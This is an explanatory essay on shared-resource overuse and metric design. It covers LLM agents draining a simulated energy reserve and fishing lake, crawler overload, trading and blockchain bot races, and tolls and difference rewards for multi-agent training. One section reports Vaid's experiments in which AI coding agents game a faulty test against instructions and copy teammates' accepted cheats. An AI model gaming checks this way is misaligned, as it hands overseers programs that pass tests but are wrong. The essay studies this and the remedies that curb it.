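*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple lake in its experiments with AI agents. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's fishing doubles, up to that limit. Five boats can therefore take 10 tons each, every month, forever. If four of them do, the fifth can also take 10, or it can take the remaining 60 and empty the lake. If it values each month's catch at γ times the previous month's, taking 10 every month is worth 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + …, or 10/(1 − γ). This exceeds 60 whenever γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.9 it is 100 tons, so even a purely selfish boat would take only 10 each month.

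But if the fifth boat expects the others to empty the lake this month, holding back would save nothing, so it should take what it can. Conservation and depletion can therefore both be equilibria among patient users, as cooperation and defection were in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Intermediate cases also exist. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites work by Dutta and Sundaram in which users who act independently get less than the best possible total but don't deplete the stock, and work by Sorger in which they deplete it if they are impatient enough.

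### An experiment with an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (July 2026) tests whether AI agents sustain a resource of this kind. In its main experiment, four copies of one model act as households that both produce and use electricity. Each has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus by day and needs 10 kWh at night, of which 3 are flexible. A household that stores its whole surplus in its own battery is still 2.75 kWh short, so the group needs 11 kWh a night from elsewhere.

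The agents can draw energy from a shared reserve, which holds up to 60 kWh, starts half full and refills each day from a renewable source. It refills fastest when half full and not at all when empty. Every round, each agent decides how much surplus to store or contribute, how much flexible demand to switch off, and how much to request from the reserve. If the reserve runs short, each agent receives the same fraction of its request, and expensive grid power covers the rest. Heavy use also reduces the reserve's capacity.

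Each agent has instructions to maintain its own service for as long as the run lasts. The instructions include an explanation that draining the reserve lowers future capacity for everyone, including the agent itself, but no request to preserve the reserve or cooperate. The agents can't communicate or see one another's withdrawals, and they don't know that the run lasts 24 rounds.

The researchers changed only the speed of renewal. They measured the "reserve gap", the average proportion by which the reserve fell short of the level where it refills fastest. A gap of 0 means the reserve never fell below that level, and 1 would mean it was always empty. Each AI model's figure below is the average of ten runs. The last two rows show computed benchmarks in which each household maximizes only its own service, valuing each round's service at 95 or 90 percent of the previous round's.

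| Peak daily renewal, against a need of 11 kWh | 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Self-interested, patient (95%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested, less patient (90%) | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when renewal could cover the agents' needs and ran it down when renewal could not. Under the greatest scarcity, the agents effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model. More than 90 percent of the grid power that the agents had to buy came in the second half of the run.

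The scarcity was mild. At a peak renewal of 9.17 kWh, the group was short by 1.83 kWh a night, so the agents could have kept the reserve stable if each had switched off about half a kWh of its 3 kWh of flexible demand. Yet in the first 12 rounds, their requests averaged between 1.04 and 1.48 times peak renewal.

Longer reasoning helped only Gemini, whose gap under the greatest scarcity fell from 0.455 to 0.102. The gaps of GPT and Grok did not change significantly.

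### Were the agents' metrics sound?

The agents' disregard for the harm they do to others can't fully explain these results, because the patient benchmark household also ignores that harm and still sustains the reserve to protect its own later service. The agents behaved more like the less patient household, as though they cared too little about their own future.

This matters for the claim that each agent pursued a sound metric. The instruction was reasonable, since it covered later rounds and explained the consequences of draining the reserve. But an agent may have acted as if its score depended only on tonight's service. That score is unsound for an agent that wants continuous service, because even a single household with a private reserve, and no one to coordinate with, would drain it by meeting every night's demand in full.

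*Draining the Energy Commons* acknowledges that limited planning, a poor understanding of renewal and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same results. Only failure to coordinate fits the case where every metric is sound, because an agent that expected the others to drain the reserve might sensibly have taken its share first. Testing one agent alone with a reserve a quarter of the size would help distinguish these explanations, but all 180 runs had four agents.

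The comparison with impatience is also less exact than the table suggests. When the researchers sped up renewal and raised demand to keep scarcity the same, the models' gaps were 0.63 to 0.72, compared with 0.193 for the less patient benchmark, so impatience at that level can't explain all of the depletion. The benchmark households also follow fixed rules, such as always requesting the same fraction of what they need, and the search for their equilibrium was approximate. The benchmark shows that self-interested users could sustain the reserve if they expected similar restraint from others, but it doesn't rule out a worse equilibrium among equally patient users.

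Draining the reserve may not have hurt every group within the 24-round runs. To hold the reserve at its starting level under the greatest scarcity, a group would have had to give up roughly 34 kWh of flexible demand over the run. The benchmark treats a kWh switched off as half as bad as a kWh bought from the grid, so this is equivalent to buying 17 kWh. The GPT groups bought 16.8 kWh on average, so they may have lost little during the run, and their main loss was that the reserve was empty at the end. Gemini and Grok groups bought 39.7 and 28.4 kWh, so they were clearly worse off even before the run ended.

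### GovSim and its replications

Earlier experiments also suggest that poor foresight explains much of the depletion. Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, in which five copies of a model share the lake described above, or an equivalent pasture or river, for 12 months. The copies harvest in private, see what everyone took, and then talk. The resource collapses if it falls below 5 units.

GPT-4o did best of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs. Most of the smaller models exhausted it in the first month or soon after. Groups that could not talk overused the resource by 22 percent more than groups that could. But the models were failing at the decision before any interaction began. When the researchers asked them individually how much to harvest, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time,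 and the models that did worst on this test also tended to exhaust the resource soonest in groups.

It often helped to give the agents one more sentence, telling them that the resource would shrink if everyone harvested more than a stated amount. This lengthened survival by an average of four months. The agents' rewards stayed the same, so the sentence must have worked by changing how they reasoned about the consequences.

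*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. The same models passed and failed as in the original. GPT-4o-mini, which was not in the original study, collapsed after one month but lasted all 12 with the added sentence. DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 without it. The researchers then reversed the story, so that housemates had to remove accumulating rubbish instead of catching fish. Eight of eleven models sustained the house in every run, compared with three that sustained the lake. The researchers describe the two tasks as mathematically equivalent, so incentives alone can't explain the difference.

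Those models are now old, and newer ones do better when the resource is plentiful. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a harder version with eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. When the agents could talk but not make binding rules, 72.5 percent of groups still had at least one member after 12 rounds if the lake stayed at full capacity, but only 20 percent did if its capacity gradually fell to 65 tons. The declining lake could still have supported five agents, but only if they saved some of the early surplus. The agents in the energy experiment similarly coped until the resource became scarce.

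The task is harder still when agents cannot communicate. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without communication on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model. With ordinary prompting, the resource lasted an average of 26.5 percent of the 12 rounds. It lasted 85.2 percent when the prompt asked each agent to work out whether they had to divide the resource, and then to take only the share that matched its assigned label. Yuan and colleagues also tried prompts that asked agents to predict what the others would do, and argue that these failed because expecting others to harvest became a reason to harvest first, which is the bad equilibrium on the lake. Their results support this only in part, since one such prompt reduced survival to 16.4 percent but two others raised it to 32.2 and 46.5 percent.

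### Crawlers on small websites

AI companies have already overloaded shared resources outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes crawlers, which download web pages automatically, competing to collect training data from small code-hosting sites. Although nobody intended this, the crawlers sent so many requests that some sites went offline, much as they would in a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker deliberately floods a server.

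Collection speed is a sensible metric for a crawler, but it leaves out the load on the server, which slows the site for other crawlers and for human visitors. Everyone loses if the site goes down, including the companies that wanted its pages. Server capacity recovers as soon as the requests stop, so in the short run this is closer to congestion than to depletion. The damage becomes lasting if the owners can no longer afford to keep the site open. A company that needs fresh copies every month has a selfish reason to prevent that, but a company that needs only one copy does not.

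## Why do many optimizers race for the same opening?

When rivals compete for a prize of fixed size, such as a research grant or the profit from a price gap between two markets, their extra effort only changes who gets it. Boats that overfish a lake, by contrast, at least catch more fish for a while. Manheim's contention models describe the wasted effort in fixed-prize contests only qualitatively, but its size can be calculated with a standard model of contests.

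### How much a contest wastes

Suppose *n* rivals compete for a prize *V*, and each receives a share equal to its own spending divided by everyone's spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. If rival *i* spends *x*ᵢ and the total is *X*, the rival earns

*V* × *x*ᵢ/*X* − *x*ᵢ.

A little more spending raises the rival's share at a rate of (*X* − *x*ᵢ)/*X*², so it is worthwhile until *V*(*X* − *x*ᵢ)/*X*² falls to 1. All the rivals face the same condition, so they spend the same amount and *X* = *nx*ᵢ. Each therefore spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend

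*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90 percent of it. With ten rivals and a prize of 100, each spends 9, receives 10 and keeps 1. If they all spent 0.9 instead, each would still receive 10 and would keep 9.1. But if one rival raised its spending to 20 while the others stayed at 0.9, it would take 71 percent of the prize and keep 51, so low spending is not an equilibrium.

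The waste grows when a small lead wins a larger part of the prize. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a general formula for contests in which shares depend on spending raised to the power τ. The example above has τ = 1. When τ is 2 or more, even two rivals earn nothing on average, because their spending uses up the whole prize.

People in laboratory contests tend to spend more than these models predict. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed the experiments and found a median overspend of 72 percent. For two rivals, that would raise the waste from 50 to 86 percent of the prize. Sheremeta's possible explanations include mistakes, a distorted sense of the odds and pleasure in winning. If some players enjoyed winning, they would have been getting something they wanted for the money.

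### Races for speed on stock exchanges

In a winner-take-all race, a tiny lead can be worth much more than it costs. Suppose six equally fast trading firms compete for profits of 60 a year, so that each earns 10 on average. A faster data link costs 8 a year. If only one firm buys the link, it wins every race and earns 60 − 8 = 52. If all six buy it, they are equally fast again and each earns 10 − 8 = 2. A firm without the link earns nothing if any other firm has it. Each firm therefore does better by buying, whatever the others do, just as each player does better by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. When all six buy, they earn 48 a year less in total than if none had.

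Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that stock exchanges create these races by processing orders continuously, one at a time. Some trading firms post prices at which they are willing to buy or sell. When the price of a closely related asset moves, these prices become out of date. Other firms then rush to trade at the old price, while the firm that posted it rushes to cancel. Even if they all see the same news at the same moment and have the same equipment, the exchange has to process one message first, and its sender wins.

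Trading firms have bought microwave links, undersea cables and space next to exchanges to trade faster than their rivals. Within about a decade, the unit for measuring their speed went from thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths.

These races are hard to see in ordinary market data, which leave out failed orders. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) instead uses a record of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. It counts a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

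Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races per company per day, about one a minute, and the races accounted for 22 percent of trading volume. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly after the first loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

An average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money when Aquilina and colleagues valued the trade one second later. But the gains add up to about £60 million a year in the UK, and the researchers extrapolate this to about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). Other investors pay for this, because firms that post prices widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover what they lose in races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate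 that eliminating the races would reduce this cost of trading by 17 percent.

The $5 billion is the size of the prize. The waste is whatever firms spend to win it, which the study did not measure. Under the contest model, that spending could be most of the prize, but six firms accounted for 82 percent of wins and 87 percent of losses, and with so few serious rivals they may keep a good part of what they win. The worldwide figure also assumes that other markets resemble London's, and the data are more than ten years old.

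If the six leading firms agreed to stop spending money on speed, they would save money, but investors would gain little. One of the firms would still trade on each out-of-date price, and the gap between buying and selling prices would stay wide. Budish and colleagues instead propose removing the profit from these trades by processing orders together in auctions held at short intervals.

### Trading bots on blockchains

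On some blockchains, automated traders, or bots, compete by making more attempts as well as by being fast. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, and each new block of transactions has limited room. The bots look for tokens that are cheaper on one of the blockchain's exchanges than on another. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, bots bid against one another for these opportunities, and most losing bids never reach the ledger. Base, Optimism and Arbitrum are cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum. Bots there can't see transactions that are still waiting, so many send a stream of speculative transactions, each of which checks prices when it runs and trades only if the trade would be profitable.

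Suppose an opportunity is worth $1, each attempt costs one cent, and chance decides which attempt gets there first. With 50 attempts, each has an expected value of two cents, so it pays to send more. That holds until there are about 100 attempts, when the total fees equal the prize and 99 attempts fail. If the fee drops to a tenth of a cent, the number rises to about 1,000. Lower fees therefore lead to more failed attempts without raising the bots' profits. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) builds a full model on this principle, in which anyone may enter and competition drives the bots' profits to zero. In the contest formula, total spending also approaches the value of the prize, since *V*(*n* − 1)/*n* approaches *V* as the number of rivals grows.

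Bots seeking price gaps accounted for 51 percent of the computing work on Base and 55 percent on Optimism in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7 percent on Arbitrum, according to *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025). These bots paid less than a quarter of the fees. Of their transactions that contacted an exchange, only 6.3 percent on Base and 12 percent on Optimism ended in a trade.

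The bots' share on Base has since fallen. Wang and colleagues, who also count bots that look for loans in default, put it above 50 percent in early 2025 but mostly below 10 percent from March to June 2026. Base had reduced its capacity in June 2025 and introduced a minimum fee that December, which it later raised, although the bots' activity rebounded for a time after two of the increases. Arbitrum doubled its minimum fee in January 2026, and the share there fell only from 21.5 percent in the three months before to 20 percent in the three months after. Both Arbitrum figures are well above the 7 percent that Solmaz and colleagues found for early 2025, but the two studies count different sets of bots.

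Extra capacity had helped much less. As Base expanded up to early 2025, the bots took about half of the added capacity and ordinary users got the rest. A 1 percent increase in the capacity target went with a 1.64 percent increase in the bots' computing work.

Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2026), in *There Will Be Spam*, checked whether the bots made money between September 2023 and July 2025. About 2 percent of the attempts on Base and 4.8 percent of those on Optimism succeeded. The cost of the failures changes the picture:

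| Network | Bots in profit, counting only fees on successful trades | Bots in profit, counting all fees |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 75% | 72% |
| Optimism | 60% | 24% |
| Base | 82% | 28% |

As a group, bots that searched for price gaps only through speculative attempts lost about 28 ether (Ethereum's currency) on Base and 31 on Optimism. Spread over nearly 11,000 bots, these losses are close to the zero profit expected under free entry. But bots that calculated part of a trade in advance and rechecked it on arrival earned about 1,437 ether from price gaps on Base. Some bots evidently have lasting advantages, contrary to the assumption that all rivals are alike.

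An owner who leaves out the cost of a bot's failed attempts has a bad metric, and some of these bots would probably have stopped if their owners had counted that cost. Better accounting wouldn't end the race, though, because each bot that left would improve the odds for the rest, which would attract new attempts until the fees again matched the prize.

The losing attempts also burden others, because they take up space that ordinary users could use and every computer that keeps the full ledger has to store them permanently. Pahari and colleagues found that 37 percent of all transactions on Base and 24 percent on Optimism did nothing except pay a fee. Known trading bots sent roughly 60 percent of these on Base and 73 percent on Optimism. The fees are not all wasted, since they pay for running the network.

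### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

An opening can also be a loophole in a check that many optimizers have to pass. Getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded is called reward hacking. If one AI agent finds the loophole and others soon follow, the result can look like another race. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, where an agent is counted once for each round it worked.

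Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, including a faulty one that every correct program failed. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test or report the problem. A cheating agent broke the rules to make its program pass that test.

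In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when this record was empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but did not receive the sentence.

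Cheating became much more common once an accepted cheat appeared in the record. Of the agents that saw one, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat, because the teams produced these records themselves, and a team with only honest work may have had a problem that was harder to cheat on. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent in GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that most of the experiments used, from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra.

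Rejecting the cheat or warning the team helped to varying degrees. These figures for GPT-5.6 Luna come from several experiments, so only large differences between them mean much:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
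| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat with no label and a warning from an honest teammate | 21% |

The reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning in the team chat worked well if the system had not yet accepted the cheat, and a second warning removed almost all the remaining cheating. An honest agent's note inside the record made little difference.

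Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round, and no submission carried a label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the later figure was 12 percent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Apart from the planted cheater, the experiment didn't control which agents had cheating neighbours, so this comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with planted records.

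Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents took on a new problem within the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. The gap nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

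Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a model can resist the pressure from the record. This may not hold for Anthropic's other models. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Contagion and rivalry

Cheating spread through Vaid's teams because seeing one agent cheat made others more likely to cheat, even though the agents weren't competing. The check could accept any number of submissions, so an agent gained nothing by cheating first and lost nothing when a teammate passed. On Base, by contrast, each additional attempt makes the others less valuable.

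Vaid offers two explanations for this. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why labels mattered and why agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. A cheat may also teach a method, which would explain why many agents copied cheats marked as rejected. Both explanations can apply at once, and neither requires competition. If the system had kept only the highest-scoring submissions, a cheat would also have pushed honest agents down the ranking, giving them a competitive reason to copy it.

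The cheating mainly harmed whoever relied on the check, since they would receive programs that passed the tests but were wrong. In a race for speed, by contrast, the racers themselves pay for equipment that leaves them no further ahead.

It is also doubtful that the agents' metrics were sound, even with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so even an agent working alone could pass only by submitting a worse program. If the agents' metric was to pass the tests, it was unsound from the start. If it was to follow all their instructions, including the rule against cheating, it was much closer to sound, but most of the agents that saw an accepted cheat pursued that metric badly.

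On either reading, the experiments show how a group can spread a failure that one agent could commit alone. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it also passes hidden tests, so that a program fitted to the visible tests would no longer succeed. This would improve each agent's own metric, but a trading firm that measures its profits perfectly would still have a reason to buy the faster link.

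## Can a metric be made to count its effects on others?

When a metric omits harm to others, the direct remedy is to add that harm to the metric and let the optimizers keep choosing for themselves. The main attraction is that nobody has to direct them one by one. A planner who assigned every driver to a road would need to know where each driver was going and how urgent the trip was. Setting the correct toll requires much less information, because drivers weigh the toll against their own circumstances.

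### A toll on the narrow road

In Pigou's two-road example, a metric can be made to count its effects on others exactly. When a share *x* of the drivers take the narrow road, each of them spends *x* hours on it and delays the others by a total of *x* hours. An authority could charge each of them for this delay with a toll worth *x* hours of a driver's time.

A driver on the narrow road now spends *x* hours travelling and pays a toll worth another *x* hours, for a total of 2*x*. If everyone takes the narrow road, that total is two hours, compared with one hour on the wide road, so drivers switch to the wide road until 2*x* = 1. Half the drivers are then on each road, which is the optimal split. The narrow road takes 30 minutes and the toll is worth another 30, so nobody gains by switching. If drivers value an hour at $20, the toll is $10.

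Each driver still bears a cost worth one hour, as before the toll. The whole gain is in the revenue, so drivers do not benefit until someone spends it. Half the drivers pay the equivalent of 30 minutes, an average of 15 minutes across all drivers. If the authority returned the revenue in equal shares, every driver would be as well off as with a 45-minute trip. The refund would not undo the toll's effect on route choice, because drivers would receive the same amount on either road.

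A charge also works in the harvest model with four users. A user gains 6.5 from taking an extra unit and the other three lose 7.5, so a charge equal to their loss exceeds the user's gain.

### Factored and learnable metrics

A toll adds to a metric that people already have. Wolpert and Tumer treat this as a special case of a broader approach, replacing each agent's metric altogether. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they present the theory behind this approach and ask what metrics a designer should give to many learning agents so that the group does well when each agent raises its own score.

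Wolpert and Tumer call agents' metrics "factored" if, whenever one agent alone changes its action, its metric improves exactly when the group's result improves. Travel time fails this test. In the Braess network with six travellers, the first to take the new link shortened their own trip by 2 units but lengthened the others' trips by a total of 28.

An agent can improve its own metric and worsen the group's result even when the individual metrics add up to that result. Total travel time, for example, is the sum of all drivers' travel times, yet a driver can shorten their own trip and lengthen the total. With factored metrics, any change that raises an agent's own score also improves the group's result, though it may lower another agent's score. Factored metrics also make the group's optimum an equilibrium, but there may be a worse equilibrium as well.

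A metric is "learnable" if it responds mainly to the agent's own action. Wolpert and Tumer measure this by dividing how much the metric varies with the agent's action by how much it varies with everyone else's. A bonus based on the profits of a company with 10,000 employees has low learnability, because an employee who works harder will hardly see the effect among everything else that affects profits.

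In general, no metric can be both perfectly factored and perfectly learnable. A perfectly learnable metric would depend only on the agent's own action. Suppose two agents choose numbers *a* and *b*, and the group's result is *a* × *b*. If *b* is 2, the group does better when *a* is 3 than when *a* is 1, since 6 is more than 2. If *b* is −2, the order reverses, since −6 is less than −2. A metric for the first agent that ignores *b* has to rank 3 and 1 the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The practical aim is therefore a factored metric with as little noise from other agents as possible.

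### The difference reward

One such metric is the difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer call "wonderful life utility" after the Frank Capra film. It equals the group's result minus what the result would have been without agent *i*:

Dᵢ(*z*) = G(*z*) − G(*z* without *i*).

The proof that it is factored is short. Suppose that agent *i* changes its action, so that *z* becomes *z*′, while everyone else stays put. Removing agent *i* leaves the same situation in both cases, so the second term is the same and cancels:

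Dᵢ(*z*′) − Dᵢ(*z*) = G(*z*′) − G(*z*).

Any gain for the agent is therefore a gain of exactly the same size for the group.

In the Braess network, three of the six travellers start on each route, and one on the upper route considers the link. With costs in place of rewards, so that lower is better, the calculation is:

| | Stay on the upper route | Take the link |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost for all six | 498 | 524 |
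| Total cost if this traveller were absent | 393 | 393 |
| **Difference** | **105** | **131** |
| Part that is the traveller's own cost | 83 | 81 |
| Part that falls on the others | 22 | 50 |

The link is better by 2 on travel time alone, but staying is better by 26 on the difference reward, and the group saves the same 26. The last row is the toll required, so a traveller who paid it would make the same choice as one with the difference reward.

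### Why not reward everyone with the group's total?

The group's total is also factored, since an agent that raises it has by definition helped the group. In the example, it too is better by 26 if the traveller stays. But its learnability is low, because when the other five travellers are trying out routes at the same time, the total may change by far more than 26 for reasons unrelated to this traveller's choice. Subtracting what the total would be without the traveller removes much of that noise.

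Wolpert and Tumer tested how much this matters in a version of the El Farol bar problem. Each week, each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights to attend a bar. A night's value to the group was proportional to *y* × e^(−*y*/6), where *y* is the number of visitors, so it was highest with six visitors. The agents learned from one of three rewards: an equal share of their night's value, the group's total over all nights, or the difference reward.

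Equal shares led to overcrowding. When only one night had any value, the total peaked at 2.21 with six agents, and a seventh reduced it to 2.18. The seventh still attended because its equal share was 0.31, more than it could earn on a worthless night. Its difference reward would have been about −0.03. With equal shares, the group's result got worse as the agents learned.

Both of the other rewards eventually led to the best result. With one valuable night, agents that received the group's total took 1,250 weeks to reach it, five times as long as agents that received the difference reward. When all seven nights counted equally, agents that received the group's total took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. The difference reward also required less communication, because an agent could calculate it from the attendance on its own night.

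The advantage holds in other tasks. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents each place one item in a bin, with the aim of using as few bins as possible. With the difference reward, 72 percent of runs came within one bin of the best result, compared with none when the reward was the group's total.

In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert also use a metric that subtracts the result the group could expect if the agent acted in its average way, instead of the result without the agent. This metric is factored too, because the subtracted term still does not depend on what the agent actually did. It is harder to calculate, but in their tests with 100 to 1,000 agents it made the best use of larger groups.

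### The routing experiments

Wolpert and Tumer applied difference rewards to simulated networks of five to eighteen routers, each of which forwards packets of data towards their destinations. They compared agents that always sent packets along the path with the lowest current cost to agents that learned from a difference reward. They ran each network with and without extra links. These are some of the average costs per packet:

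| Network and traffic at its two sources | Shortest path, without → with extra links | Difference reward, without → with extra links |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, 2 and 1 | 8.07 → 10.40 | 8.07 → 7.88 |
| Larger network, 2 and 2 | 143.6 → 124.4 | 143.7 → 126.9 |
| Larger network, 4 and 4 | 165.4 → 197.7 | 166.0 → 165.6 |
| Larger network, 6 and 6 | 186.7 → 205.1 | 187.4 → 191.6 |

Wolpert and Tumer report that costs were up to 32 percent higher for shortest-path agents than for agents with difference rewards. That figure matches the gap in the first row after the new link opens, but their results for the same network with one packet at each source imply a gap of 41 percent. Across all 26 combinations of network and traffic, extra links raised the cost 18 times for shortest-path agents, by up to 31 percent, and five times for agents with difference rewards, by up to 7 percent. Shortest-path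 agents did slightly better in light traffic, where agents hardly get in one another's way.

The designed agents needed a good deal of information about how each router's cost rises with its load and which packets a routing decision affects. Wolpert and Tumer approximated the affected packets crudely, removing all those with the same destination in the same wave of traffic and ignoring effects on later waves. Each router could work out its own part of the reward from local information and pass it on, much as routers already exchange routing tables.

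The agents then had to learn which choices earned a high reward. In the experiment, a version of the algorithm with full information about the loads made some of their decisions, as a stand-in for a better learning method. Without this help, the designed agents did only about as well as shortest-path agents in the six-traveller network and worse in the larger one. The results are good evidence for the metric, but weaker evidence that agents can learn from it unaided.

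### Training teams of language models

Developers face the same problem when they train several language models as a team using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The team gets one reward for its final answer, so the developer has to work out how much each agent contributed, a problem called credit assignment. The work on teams is recent, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, counts only six multi-agent papers among 69.

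Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) proved in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that if a baseline doesn't depend on an agent's own output, subtracting it from the shared team reward doesn't change the average direction in which the reward pushes that agent. Subtracting the baseline can therefore help only by reducing noise. Their experiments on school mathematics problems fit this result. Nine agents learned faster with the baseline subtracted than with the shared reward alone, but with three agents there was no clear difference.

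Ben-Gal and Tong also show the problem with rewarding only the agent whose answer the system uses. Suppose a router picks agent 1's answer 80 percent of the time and agent 2's otherwise, and the reward for a correct answer is 1. When both answers are correct, agent 1 receives 0.8 on average, although the team would do just as well without agent 1. The agent learns to get its answer picked, partly by taking reward from the other agent, much as rivals in a contest spend money to take a larger share of the same prize.

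Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, applied the difference reward to a team of two. A "Thinker" writes out reasoning, and a "Solver" uses it to answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's score when it works alone. In the main comparison, which covered four models, this raised accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 1 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward. Results on other problem sets were mixed. On one set of contest problems, they ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. Unlike a shared reward, the method needs extra runs without the Thinker. It also can't calculate the Solver's credit in the same way, because without a Solver there is no answer to score.

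In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that removing an agent also makes later agents read something they would never normally see, so the comparison measures the value of having the agent at all rather than the value of what it wrote. They instead replace one message with an alternative from the same agent and rerun the rest of the task. This works if the team's written record contains everything that affects what happens next, but it isn't guaranteed to work if an agent relies on something outside the record, such as a website that has since changed.

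In a team of two, this method beat a shared score by 8.28 points on the same kind of mathematics test, but it becomes less useful in long chains. Chen and colleagues checked whether two separate sets of reruns ranked the alternatives for the opening message in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents but 0.01 with ten, mainly because the opening message made almost no difference to the result with ten agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that the reruns also take more computation as the record gets longer and contains more messages.

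*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) estimates from existing results how much each agent's action adds to the team's reward, then simulates how later agents would respond to a different action, without scoring any reruns. Its baseline extends Tumer and Wolpert's average-action comparison to agents that act in sequence. The shortfall in reward during training was 17 percent smaller than with the best comparable method on science questions, and 61 percent smaller than with a shared reward on programming tasks. The basic version assumes that the team's reward is the sum of the agents' contributions, which is doubtful when agents build on one another's work.

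One developer owned all these teams, chose the objective and trained every member. The experiments can therefore help show whether a designer can estimate each agent's effect, but not whether agents with separate owners would adopt such a reward.

### Conditions for success

If the group's objective is wrong, a factored metric such as a difference reward spreads the error to every optimizer. In the bar experiment with seven equal nights, the highest total came from putting six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 together on the seventh, which 132 people might not agree to. A toll that minimizes total driving time doesn't account for exhaust fumes unless someone includes them in the total.

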